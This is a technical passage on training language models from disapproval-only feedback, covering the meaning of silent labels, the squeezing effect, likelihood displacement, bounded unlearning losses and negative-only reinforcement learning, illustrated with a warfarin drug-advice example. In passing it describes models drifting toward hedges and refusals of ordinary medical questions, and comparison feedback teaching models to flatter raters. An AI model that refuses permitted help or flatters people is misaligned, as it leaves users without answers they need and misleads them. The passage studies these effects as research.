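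They also found that overestimating people's rationality does much more harm than underestimating it. The warfarin example shows why. The judge mistakenly disapproves of the correct answer, A, 10% of the time. With $\rho$ at 2, one such mistake cuts the learner's belief in the naproxen explanation from 33% to 6%. With $\rho$ at 0.5, which assumes a much less reliable judge, the belief falls only to 23%. The physicians in the Nairobi study agreed poorly about errors, so a learner that treated each "bad" as correct would probably become confident far too quickly.

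Ghosal and colleagues estimated people's rationality by asking them to give feedback according to a reward function the researchers already knew. In a study with seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult to give. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A hospital could do something similar by mixing answers with known errors into the ones its doctors review, although a study of seven people navigating a grid is weak evidence that this would work.

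Metz and colleagues compared the widest range of feedback, testing all six types they define. They trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of simulated feedback of each type, then used them to train agents in ten environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors, ratings and comparisons became noticeably less accurate, while descriptions were less affected. Part of that advantage may come from the simulation, which built each description by averaging the true reward over a cluster of similar situations. People who describe what they want don't have access to the true reward. The ratings ran from 1 to 10, so the results don't show how well feedback that said only "bad" would have worked.

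An accurate reward model didn't guarantee a good agent. In one environment the learned rewards closely matched the true ones and the agent still did poorly, while in another the match was weak and the agent did almost as well as an expert. Ranking types of feedback by how well they identify the reward, as Jeon and Larian do, may therefore not predict which type produces the best behaviour.

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a language model's situation. Crowdworkers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway, and the chatbots could search the internet. The workers marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they explained what was wrong and identified the step that had failed. They then supplied a better search query, picked out the relevant search result or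 wrote a better reply. The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different parts of this feedback, then had people talk to the new versions.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Good/bad labels, used to rank finished replies | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good/bad labels, used to steer each token | 37.8% | 55.5% |
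| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the step that failed, plus good/bad labels | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Labels helped both chatbots, and they helped SeeKeR more than corrected replies did, possibly because SeeKeR already gave good replies about half the time. Xu and colleagues point out that ranking a model's replies can only work if at least one of them is good. BlenderBot 2 had fewer good replies to choose from, and it gained more from corrected replies.

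The labels included approvals, which weakens this result as support for disapproval labels. Just over half of the replies in the first round of training data were marked "good", and the token-steering method used those replies as examples to imitate. That round also had labels on 38,523 replies but only 6,601 rewritten ones, so the table shows the total effect of each source of feedback, not the effect of a single label or correction. The written comments might have done better with a different training method, since the researchers simply trained the chatbots to reproduce them.

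### What silence means

In disapproval-only data, most answers have no mark. The judge may have approved of an unmarked answer, disliked it but not enough to click, or never read it. Whether a learner can recover the missing approvals depends on which of these is most likely.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, worked out what silence implies when a trainer can reward an action, punish it or do nothing. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the trainer misjudges an action. Let $\mu_+$ be the chance that they stay silent about an action they consider correct, and $\mu_-$ the chance that they stay silent about one they consider wrong. Then

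$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{correct})=(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ +\varepsilon\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence}\mid\text{wrong})=\varepsilon\mu_+ +(1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$$

A judge who can only disapprove always stays silent about answers they consider good, so $\mu_+$ is 1. Suppose this judge misjudges 10% of answers and stays silent about 10% of those they consider bad. Silence then follows 91% of good answers and 19% of bad ones, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 4.8. That is fairly strong evidence, and it would provide much of the information that an explicit approval would.

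Silence is much weaker evidence that an answer is good if the judge is indifferent and marks only 10% of the answers they consider bad. Silence then follows 99% of good answers and 91% of bad ones, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is good by less than 1.1. Even if the judge is as careful as the one in the first calculation, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.1 when they read one answer in eight, which is about the share of responses that the Nairobi clinicians rated. To make use of silence, a developer needs to record which answers the judges read and have some idea of how often they leave a bad one unmarked.

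People seem to rarely teach by punishing mistakes and ignoring successes. Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the trainers mostly rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. They usually responded to both in another 93 sessions, and mostly punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones in only 6. Paid workers who trained a dog, robot, snake or arrow mostly responded to both, and focused on punishment in 4 of 519 sessions. None of these people were experts assessing dangerous advice, but the results suggest that disapproval-only data usually reflects how a developer collects or filters feedback rather than how people would choose to teach.

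A learner that assumes the wrong feedback strategy can misread silence. If it assumes a trainer punishes mistakes, it will treat silence as approval, but when a trainer only gives rewards, silence signals disapproval. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested a solution in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). One version of their learner ignored silence and learned the task perfectly in 23% of sessions. Another inferred each trainer's strategy from the feedback so far and learned the task perfectly in 50%.

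That solution relies on knowing some of the right answers, so that the learner can see how the trainer responds to them. The dog has only four directions to choose from, so three punishments would be enough to identify the correct one. Ruling out medical answers one at a time would be far too slow, so a developer with only disapprovals would need another source of answers known to be good.

The meaning of silence can also change during training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes a strategy in which trainers praise a good action less and less as the learner adopts it, so that silence comes to mean the learner already knows what to do. In another, trainers praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement, then punish it once the learner can do better. A model trained on old and new labels together could get both good and bad labels for the same answer,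 even if the judge was sensible throughout.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts two accounts of how people teach. In the first, a teacher uses rewards and punishments to shape behaviour directly, as treats shape a dog's. In the second, which the paper supports, the teacher uses them to tell the learner something. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments that point the same way. A model in which people comment on each action fitted their feedback better than one in which they expect the learner to maximise its total reward. People on the receiving end also seem to treat punishment as communication. *Punishment* found that they expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as one that hurts, and that they readily look for the message.

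The virtual dog learned better when the software treated feedback this way. In an earlier comparison by Loftin and colleagues, a learner that treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which action was correct mastered the task in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated feedback as a number to maximise did so in 17% and 19%. A pharmacist who clicks "bad" may likewise be trying to tell a language model about naproxen, but the model usually receives a low score for the whole answer, including its correct warning.

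## Where probability goes when a response is pushed down

Suppose a trainer acts on the pharmacist's "bad" by making response B, the naproxen answer, less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so the probability B loses goes to other responses. Because of how the training update is calculated, it goes mostly to responses the model already gives often.

### One penalty, step by step

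A language model computes a score for each option, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. In a real model the options are next tokens, and a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It is simpler to start by treating each of the five responses as one option with its own logit.

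Training by gradient descent moves each logit in the direction that reduces some quantity, and moves it further if the quantity is more sensitive to it. Here the quantity is $\pi_y$, the probability of the penalised response $y$. Differentiating the softmax gives the changes for a step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_y\,\pi_v\quad\text{for every other response }v$$

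*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the update for models that learn only from their own wrong answers. The update lowers the penalised response's logit and raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's current probability.

Penalising B with a step size of 5 lowers its logit by 1.05. The logits of A (the correct answer) and C (the hedge) each rise by 0.375, the logit of D (the refusal) by 0.225, and the logit of E (the expert answer) by 0.075. After the softmax, B's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10. A and C each rise from 0.25 to 0.34, D rises from 0.15 to 0.17, and E stays at 0.05.

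The rare expert answer gains almost nothing. The correct answer and the hedge gain the same amount because they started equally likely and the update doesn't depend on quality.

### The squeezing effect

Many training methods push down the logarithm of the probability instead. This removes the factor $\pi_y$ from both formulas, so the push no longer weakens as the penalised response becomes rare. A step size of 1.5 then has the same effect on B as the step above. The table shows what happens if the trainer repeats that penalty on the same stored answer.

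| Response | Start | After 1 penalty | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific and correct | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| B, recommends naproxen | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| C, hedged | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| D, refusal | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| E, excellent expert answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The first penalty produces most of the useful reduction in B's probability. By the third, B has almost no probability left to lose, and the penalty mainly moves probability from the refusal and the expert answer to the two most likely responses.

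Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that the penalised option always falls and that the most likely of the others always rises. The rest may go either way. For a small step on the log-probability, the softmax formula implies that an unpenalised response $v$ gains only if

$$\pi_v+\pi_y>\sum_j \pi_j^2$$

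The right-hand side is the chance that two responses drawn from the model are the same, so it is high when a few responses hold most of the probability. It starts at 0.24 in the example. B's probability of 0.30 already exceeds that, so a small penalty on B raises the probability of every other response.

Penalising an unlikely response, by contrast, can lower the probability of other responses too. If a judge mistakenly objects to the expert answer, which has a probability of 0.05, another response needs a probability above 0.19 to gain. With the full step of 1.5, the expert answer drops to 0.01 and the refusal also loses a little. Nearly two-thirds of the probability they lose goes to the naproxen answer, which rises to 0.34. The effect is stronger in a model that strongly favours one response. If that response had a probability of 0.90, a small penalty on a response at 0.02 would lower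 the probability of every response except the favourite.

Penalties fall on unlikely responses mostly when training is off-policy, meaning it uses stored responses written by people, another model or an older version of the same model. Ren and Sutherland tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses by widening the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected one. They used 5,000 pairs and models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The preferred response, the rejected response and every rephrasing they tracked became less likely, while probability moved to the tokens the model already ranked first. The log-probability of a string built from those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, although such a string isn't necessarily a good answer. This may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases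 after long preference training.

A developer who trained this year's medical model on complaints about last year's model would run the same risk. The new model would rarely give many of the answers people had complained about, so penalising them would prevent few errors while greatly strengthening its existing habits.

### Why penalising a model's own errors can preserve variety

Zhu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained models only by penalising wrong answers to maths problems. The entropy of the models' output, a measure of its variety, stayed close to that of the starting models. When they only rewarded right answers, entropy fell quickly.

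The difference comes largely from which responses are penalised. These models were learning from answers they had just written, so an answer the model gives 30% of the time makes up about 30% of the answers judged, and one it has nearly stopped giving is rarely judged. The average push against an error therefore weakens as the error becomes rare. If a wrong answer dominates, with a probability of 0.80 for example, penalising it spreads probability over the alternatives.

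Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) state in *Beyond the Sampled Token* that penalising a model's top-ranked token can flatten the distribution, while penalising a lower-ranked token shifts probability towards the top-ranked one. When they tracked token probabilities during training, penalties alone slowed the concentration on the top token but didn't stop it. Their method applies an extra penalty only when the wrong token is top-ranked.

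Penalties may preserve variety without restoring what earlier training suppressed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that penalties return probability to dominant tokens and fail to revive valid alternatives. On 1,000 maths problems, a model's first choice matched the next token of a reference solution 83.84% of the time, while its top eight choices included that token 97.47% of the time. A model that only ever used its first choice would therefore miss about 16% of the reference tokens. That probably overstates the damage, since a different token can also lead to a correct solution. Their method also pulls the model towards the starting model's other top choices whenever training penalises an error.

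The expert answer to the warfarin question fares worst because it starts with a low probability. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that when the correct solution has a low probability, penalising a model's own responses has much the same effect as penalising stored ones. Penalising frequent errors can keep several common answers likely without making a rare one likely.

Most of this theory describes penalties in isolation, which is the situation in disapproval-only training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, checked whether it holds over a whole training run. They measured whether earlier updates had pushed the model towards the answers it gave at the end of training. In negative-only training the updates did so consistently, even though no one had shown the model a better answer. In two common reinforcement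 learning methods that also reward good responses, the penalties mostly counteracted the rewards. Squeezing therefore describes disapproval-only training better than it describes the mixed training that most models receive.

### Training for refusal that reduced refusals

Penalties can also lower the probability of the behaviour a trainer wants. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when preferred responses become less likely during preference training, even though the gap between them and the rejected ones widens as intended.

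In one experiment, researchers used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model preferred refusals to answers. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, a reward model chose between them. Although the only goal was refusal, refusal rates on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test requests.

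The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. Training then raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of another that was nearly the same. A smaller experiment by Razin and colleagues shows why this can backfire. They trained models on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

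Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, how negative it is and how emphatic it is: "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). To get a word's logit, the model multiplies each number by the matching number in its internal state and adds the results. Training to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts that state by the difference between the two words, (−0.2, −1). The logit of "Never" falls by 1.24 and that of "No" by only 0.2, so the gap widens as intended. But the logit of "Yes" rises by 0.2, because subtracting "Never" from "No" cancels most of the negativity they share and leaves a slight shift towards agreement. If the rejected word had been "Yes", the shift would have been (2, 0), and the logit of "No" would have risen.

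For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle h^+,h^-\rangle-\lVert h^+\rVert^2$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score means the model represents the two more similarly. The score predicted which pairs caused displacement, while counting the differences in wording did not. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a term that directly increased the probability of preferred responses. But this discards 95% of the data, which would be a serious drawback where a doctor has to spend time on each label.

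Displacement isn't always harmful. Razin and colleagues call it benign when the probability moves to responses as good as the preferred one. They suspect this is common in general training, since DPO often improves models.

Later work has confirmed the fall in probability more than the fall in refusals. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained four models on two datasets and tracked log-probabilities. In the smallest model, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the model's top choice rose by 5.85. Their fix weakens the penalty once a rejected response is unlikely. With this fix, the log-probability of preferred responses rose by 1.2 to 1.3.

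Mouiche and Bahi also tested a fix from Ren and Sutherland, which first trains the model to imitate both responses in each pair so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely. Ren and Sutherland had found that ChatGPT, as a judge, chose the resulting model's answers up to 69% of the time. Mouiche and Bahi found that the preferred responses still fell by 12.2. Both results could be right, since a model can write better answers while giving less probability to the particular ones in its training data.

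Other fixes change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tests one on summaries of Reddit posts, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that acts mainly on unlikely tokens. The problem is still being studied, and *Suan* (2026) attributes it to the way most direct preference methods compute their updates.

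All of these experiments used pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses, not disapproval labels alone. Disapproval-only training doesn't push up a preferred response, so it has less to counteract this kind of side effect. The refusal result suggests that penalising one response can also make similar responses less likely. This happened to refusals in the safety experiment, and it could happen to specific answers in a medical domain where judges mostly object to them.

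### Penalties with no lower limit

Another fault of the log-probability penalty is that training can always reduce the loss further, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *As Simple as Fine-tuning* that the push also gets stronger as the response's probability falls. Its strength is proportional to $1-\pi_y$, which for B rises from 0.70 at the start to 0.97 once B's probability has dropped to 0.03.

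The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, where developers try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. Unlearning resembles disapproval-only training because the data can consist entirely of things the model shouldn't say. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) applied the plain log-probability penalty to a model that had learned biographies of 200 fictitious authors, to make it forget 5% of them. The model briefly got better at forgetting, then lost its general abilities and began to write gibberish.

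Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO with the preferred response removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. This loss can't go below zero. If $\rho$ now stands for the ratio of the two probabilities, the update equals the plain penalty multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. That factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta$ at 1, it falls to 0.18 when the response is a tenth as likely as it was. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the response has to become ten billion times less likely to get the same reduction. For a long response that isn't as extreme as it sounds. It is a fall of 23 in log-probability, less than the fall Mouiche and Bahi measured for rejected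 responses.

Zhang and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than the plain penalty. Earlier methods struggled to make a model forget 10% of the authors, while versions of NPO gave reasonable results at 50%. The best versions also trained on material the model was supposed to keep, so the improvement isn't due to the bounded loss alone.

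Mao and colleagues designed a loss whose push is strongest at the starting probability and weakens linearly as the probability rises or falls. For B, the push would be half as strong at 0.15 and a tenth as strong at 0.03. The method can train on single responses marked good or bad, without pairs. It roughly matched the best alternatives on chat benchmarks and did less damage to reasoning.

Neither loss changes where the probability goes. The other responses' logits still rise in proportion to their current probabilities, and the expert answer still starts at 0.05. Both losses help by weakening the penalty before it reaches the range where squeezing is worst. But preventing gibberish doesn't guarantee useful answers. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that only said "I don't know" could score well on forgetting and badly on usefulness.

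### Punishing the correct parts of an answer

So far we have treated each response as a single option, but a real model writes one token at a time. A low score for the whole naproxen answer therefore usually penalizes every token, including those in its correct warning.

Splitting the warfarin example into two choices, an opening and a recommendation, shows the effect. The model opens with the bleeding warning with probability 0.60 (responses A, B and E), hedges with probability 0.25 and declines with probability 0.15. After the warning, it recommends naproxen half the time. The table applies the log-probability penalty in three ways, each with a step size of 1.5.

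| Response | Start | B as a single option | Both of B's choices penalised | Only the naproxen choice penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific and correct | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| B, recommends naproxen | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| C, hedged | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| D, refusal | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| E, excellent expert answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Penalising both choices makes the hedge the most common response and raises the probability of the refusal to 0.21. The correct answer gains little probability and the expert answer loses some, because both begin with the warning that training has made less likely. The hedge and the refusal share nothing with B, so the penalty doesn't apply to them. A model can therefore become more cautious even if the judge objected only to naproxen. Penalising the naproxen choice alone moves nearly all the lost probability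 to the correct answer.

The example exaggerates how separate the responses are, since a hedge and a specific answer usually share some wording. But *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in real models. The study looked at GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. With right-or-wrong scoring, every token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty. The researchers made one update per maths question and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it fell. When they removed the penalties, the gains for many of these questions were several times larger.

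The worst-affected questions tended to be those whose "wrong" answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. The same is probably true in expert domains, where a response can be accurate except for one drug name or dose.

Removing penalties altogether lowered average performance by 1.3% in one model. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on the tokens that did most to hold back the correct answers, which improved results in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Their method finds those tokens by comparing wrong answers with correct answers to the same question, but a dataset of disapprovals alone has no correct answers to compare.

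## When disapproval alone improves a model

Training on penalties alone has improved models in several experiments, sometimes as much as training on both right and wrong answers. These results are the best argument for collecting only disapprovals, but they depend on conditions that are easy to miss because they can't be seen in the disapprovals.

### Learning mathematics from wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They had each model write eight answers to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, and a program checked the answers. In the negative-only condition, the researchers ignored the right answers and lowered the probability of every token in the wrong ones, so each wrong answer got only a disapproval label.

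They measured the results with Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For each problem they drew $n$ answers, counted the correct ones, $c$, and calculated the chance that a random $k$ of the answers would include a correct one:

$$\text{Pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, the measure shows whether the model can reach the right answer at all. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a Pass@1 of 5% on it but a Pass@64 of 96%.

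After negative-only training, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 94.0% Pass@1 on the MATH test problems, compared with 93.9% after GRPO, which also rewards right answers. Its Pass@64 was 98.0%, compared with 98.2% after GRPO. Training on right answers alone didn't improve this model.

The second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shows what each signal contributes. AIME 2025 is a harder competition.

| Answers used in training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
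|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Right only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalties gave nearly all of the improvement in accuracy and, unlike rewards, didn't reduce the range of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences in its last column amount to one to four problems. The range of problems solved over many attempts matters less to a patient, who sees one answer and has no checker to pick the best of 256.

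In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the penalties brought out an ability that the model already had. Before this training, it scored 94.5% on MATH in its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode switched off. Negative-only training became harmful after hundreds of updates, but the version that gave right answers a tenth of the weight did not.

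Later work suggests that bad answers matter in ordinary training too. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) split each update into the part from good answers and the part from bad ones, then measured the angle between each part and the combined update. The angle was 28.0° for bad answers and 40.5° for good ones, so bad answers had more influence on the update's direction. This doesn't show that bad answers alone would be enough.

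The choice of errors also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trained a separate model to write plausible wrong solutions, whose reasoning looked sound and whose errors were mostly subtle errors of knowledge. Training on these solutions improved results across three models, while simpler ways of adding negatives often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. The naproxen answer is a similarly plausible error, but it shares most of its text with a correct answer. Deng and colleagues found that penalising the whole of a nearly right answer can hold back the right ones. Near-misses may therefore be the most instructive errors, but also the riskiest to penalise without showing where the mistake is.

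*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removed the checker. In this method, a model attempts a problem, then writes a prompt that would make it reason badly, for instance by acting as a "careless reasoner". The method compares the probability of each token in the attempt with and without that prompt. If the prompt makes a token more likely, training penalises the token in proportion to the difference. The method also includes a KL penalty. Average scores on seven maths benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Pei and colleagues think the smallest model gained least because it wrote weaker descriptions of bad reasoning. All the training signal was negative, but it was far more detailed than a disapproval label because it identified the suspect tokens.

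### What holds the model in place

Human disapprovals can make a chatbot less harmful too, if something keeps the model from losing its other abilities. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, developed a method called D2O (distributional dispreference optimisation) for training on responses that people had marked as unsafe. For each of about 14,000 prompts they used one such response and 11 responses that the model had written itself. Training minimises

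$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,g_{\mathrm{own}}-\alpha\,g_{\mathrm{unsafe}}\right)$$

where $g_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$ is the change in the unsafe response's log-probability since the start of training, and $g_{\mathrm{own}}$ is the average change for the model's own 11 responses. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The loss falls when the unsafe response becomes less likely or the model's own responses become more likely. Averaging over 11 responses means that one bad one does little damage.

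Nobody labelled the model's own responses, which the researchers generated by adding 11 moral instructions to the prompts. Some asked the model to avoid harmful or illegal content, one to avoid "legally questionable or dangerous advice", and another to adopt the tone of a caring friend or therapist. The instructions mattered a great deal. The table gives scores from two reward models for versions of Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot.

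| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 |
| D2O, own responses written without the instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| Unsafe responses only | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| Instructed responses only | −1.44 | −13.53 |

D2O worked much better than either ingredient alone. It also beat DPO trained on the full dataset of nearly 300,000 human-labelled pairs, which reached −3.16 on harmfulness. But most of the improvement disappeared without the moral instructions. People had only disapproved of specific responses, so the description of good behaviour came from the instructions.

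Helpfulness fell slightly under D2O. In a test on another model, Phi-3-mini, Duan and colleagues replaced the model's own responses with better ones that GPT-4o had checked. Harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, because disapproval had already removed most of the harm it could. The better responses did raise helpfulness, from −2.16 to 0.78.

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, use the starting model itself as the anchor. Their method, PMPO, can train on accepted responses, rejected responses or both. With rejected responses alone, it maximises

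$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the set of rejected responses. The two models appear in the opposite order from the usual KL penalty, so the cost is highest when training nearly eliminates something that the starting model often wrote.

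PMPO treats each response as either accepted or rejected, so the chance of acceptance is one minus the chance of rejection. If $\beta$ equals one divided by the overall disapproval rate, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the share of judges who accept it, then rescales. Training on approvals would lead to the same policy. In principle, a developer who knows what the starting model writes and which of its answers judges reject doesn't need approvals.

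In the warfarin example, the overall disapproval rate is 21%, so $\beta$ should be about 4.7. The naproxen answer then falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The correct answer rises from 0.25 to 0.29, the hedge from 0.25 to 0.31, the refusal from 0.15 to 0.19 and the expert answer from 0.05 to 0.06. The anchor prevents the expert answer from being squeezed. The hedge still becomes the most common response because it passes more often than the correct answer.

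A smaller $\beta$ can ruin the result. The naproxen answer makes up 30% of responses but 85% of disapprovals, so if $\beta$ is below about 2.8, the anchor can't balance the penalty and the answer's probability falls to zero at the optimum. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on four responses to each prompt, treating the two that a reward model ranked lowest as rejected. Training on rejected responses alone raised the reward only when $\beta$ was above about 1, and more slowly than training on accepted and rejected responses together. Training on accepted responses alone was stable even without the KL term.

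The effect was larger in a robotics experiment from the same work. A robot arm that imitated 140,000 recorded attempts at stacking objects earned an average reward of 24, because many of the attempts were bad. Adding labels for good moves in the first 40,000 attempts raised the reward to only 26. Adding labels for bad moves raised it to 77, and adding both raised it to 93. The researchers built the dataset to make the effect strong. It also contained many successful attempts, so the robot still had good ones to imitate once the penalties had steered it away from the bad ones.

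### The case for prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, offers a general explanation for results like these. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on who is asking and why, and on how accuracy, tone, length and other qualities trade off. By contrast, prohibitions such as "do not fabricate citations" are finite in number, stable across contexts and possible to check one by one. Each new prohibition removes some responses and never restores any removed earlier. After enough of them, "any response within the feasible space is approximately acceptable".

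The argument draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Using only disapproval may also avoid a problem with comparisons, which can teach a model to flatter people because raters often prefer responses that agree with them. A list of clear violations needn't contain that bias.

But prohibitions can conflict even though adding one never makes a forbidden response permissible again. Suppose one rule forbids giving specific drug advice to a patient nobody has examined, and another forbids withholding a warning that could prevent a serious bleed. When the patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, a warning breaks the first rule and a refusal breaks the second. Together the rules shrink the set of permitted responses, as Cheng says they will, but they leave it empty.

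A developer could remove the conflict by dropping the rule against withholding information. A refusal would then satisfy every remaining prohibition, since it contains no false claim, dangerous instruction or fabricated citation, but it is plainly not an acceptable answer to someone about to take ibuprofen. To rule out such refusals, the developer has to forbid unhelpfulness, and deciding how much help is enough requires the same weighing of context that prohibitions were meant to avoid.

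The other premises are also weaker in medicine than in Cheng's examples. The list of rules may be finite, but a rule against errors covers an unlimited number of false statements. Whether naproxen is a mistake depends on the patient. The physicians in the Nairobi study agreed only slightly better than chance on whether an error was present, so physicians may not be able to apply a rule reliably even if it seems checkable on paper.

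The mathematics results don't fill this gap. A checker that rejects every wrong solution and every refusal leaves only right solutions. It applies a complete standard of correctness rather than a list of forbidden behaviours, and applying that standard usually requires knowing the right answer.

Cheng also cites Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a model on single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of on pairs. KTO draws on a psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Cheng takes this as a sign that a disapproval carries more information than an approval. Measured in bits, it does so only if disapprovals are rarer. KTO also trains on both kinds of label, so its success isn't evidence that approvals are unnecessary.

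Cheng's conclusion is more modest than the general argument. Cheng accepts that prohibitions may not be able to define helpfulness, creativity and tone, and recommends keeping positive preferences for them. The Phi-3-mini result fits this recommendation well. It offers little support for training a medical model on disapprovals alone, because a medical answer has to be helpful as well as safe.

### Tasks the model can't already do

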